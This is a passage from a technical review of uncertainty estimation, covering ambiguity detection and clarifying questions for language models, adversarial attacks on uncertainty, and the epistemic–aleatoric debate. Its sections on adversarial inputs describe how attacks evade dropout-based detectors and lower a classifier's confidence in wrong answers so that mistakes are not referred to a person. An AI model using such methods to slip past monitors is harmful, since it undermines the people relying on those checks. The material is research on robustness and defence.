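The formula has the same form as the one for mutual information between a prediction and the parameters, but Hou and colleagues reverse the interpretation of its terms. They interpret disagreement, which is now between readings of the question, as aleatoric uncertainty. They treat the remaining entropy as a rough measure of the model's ignorance, and concede that this departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

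The method was tested with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a data set that marks which questions are ambiguous. Disagreement between clarifications identified ambiguous questions with a score of 0.717, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.549, and an ensemble that varied the worked examples in the prompt, as a substitute for varying the weights, scored 0.536. The method scored 0.898 when it used the data set's own clarifications instead of generated ones. Much of its error therefore came from failing to find the possible readings.

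Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the context in another way. As Tomov and colleagues describe it, the program tells the model that a certain answer is possible and then asks the question again. A model that has good grounds for its answer should be less easily swayed. One measure of the sway is the mutual information between successive answers y₁ and y₂:

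I(y₁; y₂ | x) = sum over y₁ and y₂ of p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × log₂ [p(y₂ | x, y₁) / p(y₂)]

where p(y₂) is the average of p(y₂ | x, y₁) over the first answers. Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start. If the second answer is independent of the first, the value is zero. If the model repeats whatever answer it has just seen 95% of the time, the value is 0.71 bits.

Bayesian updating gives a reason to expect this to work. A learner that treated the first answer as a correct label would update its hypotheses, and its next prediction would change only if the hypotheses disagreed. For the tank in sunshine, with rules that give 0.95 and 0.05, the value would be 0.55 bits. It cannot exceed the mutual information with the parameters, which is 0.71 bits here. But a language model may repeat a suggested answer merely because it appears in the prompt, or ignore it despite having no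 good answer of its own. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading context.

### Questions with several right answers

Clarification does not help if a precise question has more than one right answer. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, for example, and a model that names different ones on different occasions need not be ignorant. Tomov and colleagues examined how well the usual measures work on such questions. They write p\* for the true distribution over answers and p for the model's, and split the cross-entropy between them:

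cross-entropy = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

They call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. To estimate p\*, they counted how often Wikipedia states each answer.

1. Take questions from AmbigQA and from *MAQA* (2024), a data set of questions with several answers, and reword each to ask for just one.
2. Search about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the listed answers.
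3. Have a language model check whether each passage really states the fact.
4. Use each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its probability, and drop any question with an answer that no passage supports.

The search found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna as the name of one princess in *Frozen*, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The finished sets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

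The table shows the probability that each method ranks a question with higher epistemic uncertainty above one with lower uncertainty. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small network that predicts the uncertainty from the model's internal activity. For mutual information, the "samples from the posterior" are Llama, Gemma and Qwen, three models from different developers.

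| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Mutual information was among the best measures of epistemic uncertainty on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues prove why it is easy for mutual information to do well when each question has one right answer. The epistemic uncertainty is then −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot assign much to the right one, so high predictive entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so high mutual information also guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

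The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. If the correct distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, a model that matches it has high entropy and no error. A model that always names Elsa has zero entropy but an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.3 bits, calculated by assigning Anna a probability of 0.01. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the methods produced rankings that were worse than chance.

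Mutual information can fail in the same way. Suppose three models are asked for one component of the fire triangle, and each assigns probability 1 to a different one: heat, fuel or oxygen. Their mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three models, even though the average of their predictions is within 0.01 bits of the distribution of these answers in Wikipedia.

The fire triangle example is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the truth in it is a mixture that none of the three models predicts. If the truth were equally likely to be any one of the models' predictions, as an exact posterior with equal weights implies, mutual information would equal the expected epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it, because both would be the average divergence from the mean prediction. The poor result on MAQA therefore suggests that three separately developed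 language models are a bad substitute for a posterior. Models trained to follow instructions are particularly unsuitable, because Tomov and colleagues found that they give a single answer to most questions, even ambiguous ones. One such model can answer "Elsa" and another "Anna" even if neither lacks any information about the film.

The choice of target also affects the results. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, and many users would not want it to match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach those frequencies with unlimited data. On TriviaQA, they compute the target from the same sampled answers as semantic entropy, which makes the two more likely to agree. When Grünefeld and colleagues used semantic entropy to identify wrong answers on TriviaQA, it scored only 0.55.

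Larger models did not solve the problem. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often gave scattered answers because they had not learned the right ones, so their entropy still indicated missing knowledge. Larger models came closer to the true answer distributions, and more of the remaining spread in their answers came from ambiguity in the question.

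### Choosing a clarifying question

When the user's request is the source of the uncertainty, the model can ask about it. The hypotheses are then possible readings of the request, and the user's reply plays the part of the label in BALD. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, represent each reading by a solution h that satisfies everything the user has specified so far. The expected information gain (EIG) from a question is Lindley's measure again, here the average fall in entropy over the solutions once the user replies. They simplify it by treating all N sampled solutions as equally probable and assuming that each one determines the reply. If n_a solutions imply the reply a, the gain from a question q is

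EIG(q) = − sum over a of (n_a / N) × log₂(n_a / N)

This is query by committee with solutions as the committee. The program works as follows.

1. Sample several solutions that fit the request.
2. Generate several candidate questions.
3. Work out which reply each solution implies for each question.
4. Ask the question with the highest EIG, add the user's reply to the request, and start again.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts words by length and does not mention ties. Eight sampled programs all sort words of different lengths correctly. On one test input with ties, four programs give one order and four give another, so asking the user for the right output gives 1 bit of expected information. On a second input, seven programs agree and one differs, so asking gives 0.54 bits. On a third, the programs split into groups of four, two and two, and asking gives 1.5 bits. As with the two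 tank rules, the programs fit everything the user has specified but conflict on a new input.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on coding problems, where running each program shows the reply it implies. After four questions, models wrote correct programs more often when the questions came from expected information gain (EIG) than when the model simply proposed them. The method also did best in an animal guessing game, where giving all sampled animals equal weight worked much better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to bias in those probabilities. Equal weights also keep an unlikely reading from disappearing, provided the sample includes it. If all eight programs break ties in the same way, for example, every question about ties scores zero.

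Real users can violate the assumption that a solution determines the reply. A user with no view on ties may answer at random, and the simplified formula then counts the noise as information, as maximum entropy sampling does. Kobalczyk and colleagues do not model such replies, and they leave open when to ask a question and when to stop.

Later methods move away from sampling solutions. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a query before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question, and chooses the question that most reduces the entropy of their grouped answers. Li, Wu and Meng train a model to ask good questions, and reward each question by

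gain = log p(y\* | conversation) − log p(y\* | conversation without the user's reply)

where y\* is the right answer and p comes from a fixed copy of the model. This gain needs no average over possible replies, but it is available only in training, when the right answer is known. A second reward favours asking when the data mark a query as ambiguous and penalises asking when they don't.

The table gives their results on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. All rows use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The answer score measures word overlap with the right answer.

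| Method | Answer score | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Training with both rewards | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Without the rewards, the model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, or never asked. The trained model still asks for clarification too often for some uses. About 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous, so in a hundred questions it would ask for clarification about 36 times, and about 22 of those requests would be unnecessary.

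In Kobalczyk and colleagues' experiments, choosing questions by EIG helped more capable models less than it helped less capable ones. Those experiments used models no newer than GPT-4o-mini, and Li and colleagues also used models from 2024, so the benefit may be smaller for the strongest models of 2026.

### Uncertainty during a conversation

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric does not work well for conversations. They point out that the definitions conflict, even for simple classifiers, and that what is reducible changes as a conversation proceeds. Hou and colleagues call the ambiguity in "Who is the president of this country?" irreducible, however well the model learns, but a chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means.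 A gap in knowledge seems reducible at first, but if the chatbot searches for the missing fact and finds nothing, the uncertainty may remain.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers study uncertainty from incomplete requests as a separate subject and let systems reduce it by asking follow-up questions. They also want systems to explain in words which answers are possible and what information would decide between them, since a single number leaves this out. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that most research still concerns single questions, although people increasingly use language models as agents that work through complex tasks.

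The argument is stronger against the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" than against measuring information gain. In the example of the missing year, asking the user provides 1 bit of information and looking up the figures provides none. If the user has named the year but the model does not know the figure, a search that finds the accounts provides 1 bit and another question to the user provides none. An agent can weigh these gains against the time and effort each action takes without first deciding which label applies.

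## Inputs optimised to look certain

Most tests of uncertainty use inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the model. They measure how often a method fails on average, which is useful when inputs arrive at random but a poor guide when a person or program searches for an input that the model scores highly.

Suppose a detector wrongly reports certainty about one candidate in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A search through a million candidates will include about 100 failures, and it will return one of them if failures get the highest scores. An optimiser can find such inputs in far fewer trials by following the gradient, which measures how the model's output changes with each part of the input.

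An attacker may alter a picture of a Soviet tank, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier answers "US". Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. An attacker may also leave the classifier's answers unchanged and alter only the reported uncertainty, so that the classifier no longer refers its mistakes to a person. An engineer who uses a model to design a new material may get a bad design even without an attacker, because optimising for a high score favours designs that the model scores too highly.

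### Conditions for an ideal model

Good enough Bayesian inference might remove adversarial examples. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an ideal Bayesian neural network has none if it meets two conditions.

- The network ignores every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image.
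- Mutual information is above a set level everywhere except close to the training inputs and their transformed copies.

Suppose a label counts as confident if its probability is above 0.9. The required level of mutual information is then 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split. The ideal networks all give the correct training labels a probability of 1, and their average prediction changes continuously, so the correct label's average probability stays above 0.9 within some distance of each training input. Beyond that distance, mutual information is above 0.47 bits. Predictive entropy is at least as high, so neither label can have a probability above 0.9. Every input therefore gets either the label of a nearby training example or no confident label.

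The condition on transformations keeps the model useful, since otherwise it could avoid errors by rejecting almost every input. In Gal and Smith's example, the inputs lie on two concentric spheres, one for each label. A model that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others.

Real networks break both conditions. Nobody can list all the transformations that leave the label of a tank photograph unchanged, and approximate posteriors often stay confident far from the data. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove an ideal network exists. Their condition on mutual information also assumes most of what a user would want the theorem to establish.

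The theorem does not resolve the tank ambiguity either. If the US tank in sunshine is close enough to a Soviet training picture, as in the Gaussian process example, the model confidently classifies it as Soviet. This is not an adversarial example under Gal and Smith's definition, because the predicted label has not changed.

They tested the idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial images of three digits. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed the label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the sampled networks. Random noise of the same size changed 3% and 23% respectively, so the attack on the sampled networks beat noise by only 9 percentage points. However, each step of the attack used the gradient of one newly sampled network, and later work found that such attacks can fail even when the model is vulnerable.

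### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, under ideal conditions, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

The proof treats the data as a thin surface within the space of all possible images. With unlimited data, a large enough network reaches zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss can change only in directions that leave the surface. The data contain no information about those directions. For each network with a given loss gradient in those directions, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. An uninformative prior gives the two networks equal weight, so their gradients cancel.

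The two-weight tank model shows the same effect. Type and dimness are equal in every training picture. Raising type by a small amount a and lowering dimness by the same amount changes the score by a × (w₁ − w₂). Under the exact posterior, w₁ − w₂ is positive as often as negative, so the average change is zero even though almost every individual network has a clear gradient.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a very large network trained to the best possible fit, samples from the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. No real network meets all these assumptions. In the tank model, a prior that favoured brightness would make w₂ larger than w₁ on average, and the remaining gradient would lead an attacker to change the brightness. Carbone and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the ideal case. The theorem also covers only the gradient at ordinary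 inputs, so it does not rule out harmful inputs a short distance away.

Their experiments seemed to support the theory, as networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still labelled 97% of handwritten digits correctly after a repeated gradient attack. But random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to 85%, so the attack had missed more harmful inputs. A later extension, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reported that Bayesian neural networks were also more robust than ordinary networks to attacks that do not use gradients.

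### Dropout uncertainty as a detector

A classifier that misclassifies an altered input might still detect the alteration. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared mutual information with predictive entropy for this purpose. They expected entropy to raise false alarms about images that are merely ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

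One experiment used a dropout network that distinguished cats from dogs, with 20 dropout samples per picture. A repeated gradient attack changed the network's label for 90% of the pictures. An altered picture had higher mutual information than an unaltered or noisy one with probability 0.73. It had higher predictive entropy with probability only 0.07, so the network was nearly always more confident about the altered picture. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would therefore have ranked the altered picture as more suspicious with probability 0.93, compared with 0.73 for mutual information. However, an attacker who knew about this detector could stop altering the picture before its entropy became so low.

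Smith and Gal also found holes in dropout's uncertainty. They arranged digit images on a two-dimensional map and measured mutual information across it. In some regions far from all the training digits, the images were nonsense, but mutual information was low and the network labelled them confidently, one of them as a 2. Gal and Smith found no such holes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and attributed dropout's holes to poor approximate inference.

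An attacker who knows about a detector can optimise against it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, including one that measures the variance of the predicted probabilities across dropout samples. This detector caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs when the attack ignored it. Their first attempt to evade it largely failed, and it still caught 60%. They then optimised each image so that many sampled networks would give it the same wrong label, and 98% of these images evaded the detector.

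Evading the dropout detector required larger changes to the images than evading any other. The average change to a digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person would notice. For photographs, the average change grew fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. Their altered digits also fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time, which suggests that separately trained networks share many weaknesses.

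One density-based detector scored each photograph by how closely its learned features resembled those of training examples with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of the altered photographs as more typical than the originals.

### Retests of Bayesian robustness

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist attacks. In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, the attack averaged the loss gradients of individual networks instead of using the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. Very large scores also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy under the repeated attack fell from the reported 97% to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. They do not dispute the theorem about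 ideal networks.

They also found errors in Smith and Gal's code, including faulty cropping of the noisy images. With the errors corrected, dropout uncertainty detected altered pictures no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests. On handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 99.3% to 1.1% for an ordinary network. Bayesian and ordinary networks also did not differ significantly under smaller changes.

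The table shows how well uncertainty worked for rejecting inputs. Half of each test set was ordinary digits, and the other half was either digits altered to get a confident wrong label or pictures of clothing, for which every answer is wrong. The program rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores about 50, a perfect detector about 87.5 and the worst possible detector about 12.5.

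| Posterior | Altered digits | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, altered to look certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Dropout | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| Variational inference over functions | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

All four methods were nearly perfect on unaltered clothing, but this did not predict how well they would do on optimised inputs. The near-exact posterior was the most robust, and it still beat random rejection on altered digits. When Feng and colleagues trained it on clothing instead of digits, it scored only 41.3 on altered images. The sampled network had about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger networks under near-exact inference remains unknown.

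Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, the measure used in these tests, so altered inputs with very low entropy also have very low mutual information. Mutual information could still be used to detect these inputs if it were even lower for ordinary inputs, but the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment showed no sign of this.

An attack that aims only to change the label can also lower uncertainty. With two labels, predictive entropy peaks when they are equally probable, then falls as the optimiser makes the wrong label more probable. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a one-step attack usually gave altered images higher uncertainty than ordinary ones, while the repeated attack gave them lower uncertainty.

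Recent studies have found that adversarial attacks can raise or lower a model's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), dropout uncertainty rose sharply on altered pictures of landmines, but the attacks did not try to lower it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. On most of 16 data sets, attacks meant to change the predicted label reduced both accuracy and predictive entropy. A rise in uncertainty under an attack that does not target it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would withstand one that also tries to lower uncertainty.

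### Lower uncertainty with the same labels

An attack can distort a network's uncertainty estimates without changing its predictions. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet photographs so that networks became more confident when wrong and less confident when right. In one example, a network became more confident in labelling a pair of binoculars as a tank than in labelling a real tank as one.

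The table gives the error rate among the photographs a network answers, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. The attacker could not see inside the network and used other networks to compute the changes.

| Method | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 45.7 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4 | 38.1 |
| One VGG16 | 8.1 | 29.8 |
| VGG16 with dropout | 8.6 | 26.1 |

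The single ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.01% both before and after the attack, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed it. With full access to another network, Galil and El-Yaniv caused almost all of its 20% most confident predictions to be wrong. The changes to the inputs can be smaller than in ordinary attacks because no input has to cross the boundary between labels. The attacker must know the true labels or have a good substitute for them.

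*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attack on the predictive entropy of a variational network trained on digits. Making unfamiliar images look certain was harder than making familiar ones look uncertain, but after the attack the network's uncertainty no longer separated the two kinds of image.

### Defences against altered inputs

Sampling more modes of the posterior helps somewhat. On handwritten digits, Gal and Smith found that a strong attack changed the label of 91% of images for one dropout network and 79% for an ensemble of four. On cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the detection score for mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77, but Feng and colleagues later found errors in the set-up this experiment followed. Neither attack tried to lower mutual information. Larger ensembles also resisted attack better in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments,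 but the damage remained severe.

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Feng and colleagues regard it as the only approach whose experimental results have held up for ordinary networks at the usual attack strengths. It protects accuracy, but Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave a network no significant protection against their attack on confidence. Feng and colleagues object that earlier work on Bayesian versions departed from proper inference and measured only accuracy.

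Newer versions of adversarial training also account for uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* fine-tunes CLIP on altered images and reports that this restores calibrated uncertainty under attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks against random mixtures of attacks and tests them against attacks on predictive entropy as well as on labels.

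Certified bounds replace such tests with proofs. Feng and colleagues note that existing guarantees for classifiers cover only changes much smaller than those the usual attacks make. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives bounds on a Bayesian model's expected loss when an attacker alters its inputs, but only for linear regression. A bound that covers only limited changes to familiar inputs also doesn't apply when a search can choose any input.

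### Designs found by search

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes offline model-based design in two stages. Engineers first train a surrogate, a model that predicts a design's quality from past results, and then search for the design with the best prediction. They cannot test new designs during the search. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) points out that a plain search is enough if the surrogate is accurate over the entire input space. In practice, according to *Diversity By Design* (2025), surrogates may overestimate the quality of unfamiliar designs, and ordinary optimisers often exploit these errors.

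A small model shows how much a few large errors matter. Suppose the true qualities of a million designs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate's errors are independent of quality. Their standard deviation is 5 for one design in 10,000 and 1 for the rest, and their mean is 0 in both groups. Among the ordinary designs, the highest prediction is about 6.9, and that design's true quality is about 3.4. Among the hundred exceptions, the highest prediction is about 12.8, so the search will almost always choose an exception, even though the true quality of that design is only about 0.5.

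A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

penalised score = average prediction − κ × standard deviation across the ensemble

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the ensemble reports the size of its errors correctly and κ is 2, the best exception falls to about 2.8 and the best ordinary design to about 4.9, so the search chooses the ordinary one. If the ensemble reports a standard deviation of 1 for the exceptions too, the best of them scores about 10.8 and still wins. The penalty therefore works only if the search cannot find designs whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates.

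Suppose a program uses the tank rules to search for the picture most likely to be labelled "Soviet", and one candidate is a blank white image. The brightness rule gives this image a probability of 0.99, but the type rule can give it only 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.745 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty (κ = 1) lowers the score to 0.5. A Soviet tank in sunshine satisfies both rules and keeps its score of 0.99. But if every network in the ensemble sorts by brightness, the blank image also scores 0.99, with no penalty.

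Similar penalties are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act inside a simulation built from recorded data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that methods typically penalise the spread of an ensemble's predictions to keep the agent out of unfamiliar situations, and that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often worsen performance. Other design methods train the surrogate to be cautious about unfamiliar designs. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that these methods define "unfamiliar" in ad hoc ways. For example, one treats the candidates from the first few steps of a search as unfamiliar, but these may not represent what a longer search would find.

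The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) finds comparatively little work that uses Bayesian methods to measure epistemic uncertainty directly in this setting. It considers such estimates even more important here than in online optimisation, where engineers can test the chosen designs and retrain the surrogate on the results. A bad result then corrects the surrogate where it was overconfident. An offline search has no such correction, so the optimiser can keep exploiting an error in the uncertainty estimate until someone builds the design.

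## Whether uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts

The best response to an uncertain prediction depends on the reason for the uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) discuss a restaurant review with the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A classifier might give a 60% probability that the reviewer liked the service. If its training data had too few hedged sentences, developers should collect more of them. If careful readers would disagree about the sentence, more examples won't help, and a person should decide how to handle it.

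This is the practical reason to divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, as Kendall & Gal and Hüllermeier & Waegeman do. By the same reasoning, a tank classifier would query the image of the US tank in sunshine and not the blurred one. Critics doubt that the division is firm enough for this use.

### How the line moves with the model

The blurred tank in middling light is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty here, but a new input can make that uncertainty mostly epistemic. Suppose a microphone also recorded every tank's engine, and one army's engines have a higher pitch than the other's. A learner with the recordings but no labels finds two rules equally probable. One gives a high-pitched tank a 0.95 probability of being American, and the other gives it 0.05.

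For the blurred tank, the average prediction and its entropy are still 0.5 and 1 bit. But mutual information rises from zero to 0.71 bits, and a single label now removes much of the uncertainty. With the microphone, uncertainty that looked like chance now counts as missing knowledge, although the tank has not changed. Wimmer and colleagues accordingly list inputs that are not enough to explain the label among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty, alongside measurement error and physical randomness.

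Low mutual information shows only that the model's own hypotheses agree, and a better hypothesis may lie outside the model. Suppose a classifier has to tell US tanks from Soviet ones using only a picture's average brightness, and 10% of the sunny pictures show US tanks. With enough labels, it gives a sunny picture a 0.9 probability of showing a Soviet tank. Predictive entropy is then 0.47 bits and mutual information is close to zero, so the errors look like noise, even though anyone who can see the tanks could label them correctly.

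*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on how someone will use an ensemble. Suppose two networks give the tank in sunshine probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A user who will deploy one of them, but has not yet chosen which, has 0.71 bits of uncertainty from the choice of network and 0.29 bits that would remain once the network is chosen. A user who will deploy their average has a single model, and by the usual convention its whole 1 bit of entropy is aleatoric. An ambiguity detector therefore has to keep the networks' separate predictions, even if the classifier uses only their average.

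### Several quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues want researchers to give up the division altogether. They start from the observation that each word covers several quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" may refer to any of these:

- the entropy that the model's prediction would have after unlimited further data
- the entropy of the process that generated the training labels
- the entropy of the process that generates the test labels
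- the expected conditional entropy of the current posterior

"Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the parameters, or mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace several of these meanings to sentences in Kendall and Gal's paper. These quantities are equal in special cases but not in general. For example, a posterior can be spread over many different settings of a network's weights that all give the same predictions.

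Their remedy is to begin with a decision. Let z be the unknown outcome, a an action and p the learner's belief about z. The uncertainty in p is the loss that the learner expects from its best action:

h(p) = minimum over a of the average over z of loss(a, z)

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, h is the entropy. Other losses can reverse the ranking that entropy gives. Suppose the loss is 100 for labelling a Soviet tank "US" and 1 for labelling a US tank "Soviet". When the probability of "US" is 0.5, the best label is "Soviet", with an expected loss of 0.5. When the probability is 0.99, the best label is still "Soviet", with an expected loss of 0.99. The second case has far less entropy but nearly twice the expected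 loss, which is the uncertainty that matters for this decision.

### What future data would change

The next step in the argument concerns the word "reducible". How far uncertainty will fall depends on which data arrive and how the learner updates on them:

expected reduction = h(current prediction) − average over future data of h(updated prediction)

For the US tank in sunshine, two equally probable rules give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. Unlimited pictures from the original two days would leave it unchanged, but unlimited labelled pictures of US tanks in sunshine would lower it by 0.71 bits, to 0.29. The reduction is smaller if the learner's approximate posterior fails to narrow as data accumulate.

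Mutual information is 0.71 bits in all these cases because its calculation assumes that the model will receive a label for this input and update exactly. That assumption is appropriate when a detector can refer the picture to a person, but not when a developer treats a high value as a reason to collect more data of the kind already in the training set.

Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the source of the data can stop mattering in the long run, but only if the model contains the truth, updating is exact, and the data cover the inputs densely. The tank pictures don't meet the last condition.

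### A forecast from the model's own beliefs

Even with suitable data, mutual information is only a forecast of how much predictive uncertainty will fall in the long run. If unlimited data would identify one setting of the parameters, mutual information is the learner's best estimate of that reduction under squared error. The estimate is correct on average if the learner's beliefs are correct, but it can be far off in a particular case.

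For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a learner starts with a uniform belief about its probability of heads. The table gives three quantities, in bits, after one toss that lands heads and after ten tosses with seven heads. The learner predicts heads with probability 2/3 in both cases.

| Tosses seen | Mutual information | True expected gain about the bias from one more toss | Actual long-run fall in predictive entropy |
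|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.197 | 0.123 | −0.082 |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 0.057 | 0.041 | −0.082 |

The learner's predictive entropy is now 0.918 bits. In the long run, more tosses will move its prediction to 1/2 and raise the entropy to 1 bit, whereas the forecast was a fall. The third column is an average over the coin's real behaviour, in which heads and tails are equally frequent, while mutual information is an average over the learner's prediction of 2/3.

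Bickford Smith and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with a fair coin and a normal distribution of unknown mean and variance. They used data sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and repeated each test 50 times. Even with exact inference and models that contained the true distribution, mutual information could be a poor forecast of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The errors came only from having too little data to predict future observations well, and they shrank as data accumulated.

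A fair coin is an unfavourable test because it has the highest long-run entropy of any coin, so the learner's expected conditional entropy is always too low for it. For a two-headed coin, mutual information would instead underestimate the long-run fall in entropy after the first head, which would be the full 0.918 bits, more than four times the forecast.

The experiments also suggest why BALD works despite such errors. In both settings, mutual information was closer to the true one-step gain about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy, as in the table. Active learning usually involves planning only one label or a small batch ahead, so the one-step gain is the relevant quantity. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that this holds in every setting.

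In their view, a high BALD score is still a reason to request a label when detecting rival hypotheses, but a low score is not evidence that uncertainty is near its minimum. They also argue that deciding whether to trust a model requires some check against the world, not just a measure of its uncertainty.

### Deriving both parts from a loss

Alamri and colleagues agree that a loss should come first, but they keep the two parts. They draw labels from each hypothesis's own prediction and score the true label probabilities on those labels. With the logarithmic loss, the average score splits into three terms:

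average loss = KL(average prediction ‖ truth) + mutual information + expected conditional entropy

The same derivation with squared error gives label-wise variance. On this view, researchers who disagree about which measure is right have chosen different losses, and they don't need axioms to settle the matter. The epistemic and aleatoric parts sum to the average loss without its first term, which Alamri and colleagues call the bias.

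A shared shortcut would appear in the bias. Suppose the true probability that the tank in sunshine is American is 0.95. The table compares two ensembles, with values in bits.

| Ensemble | Bias | Mutual information | Expected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half sort by type, half by brightness | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| All sort by brightness | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

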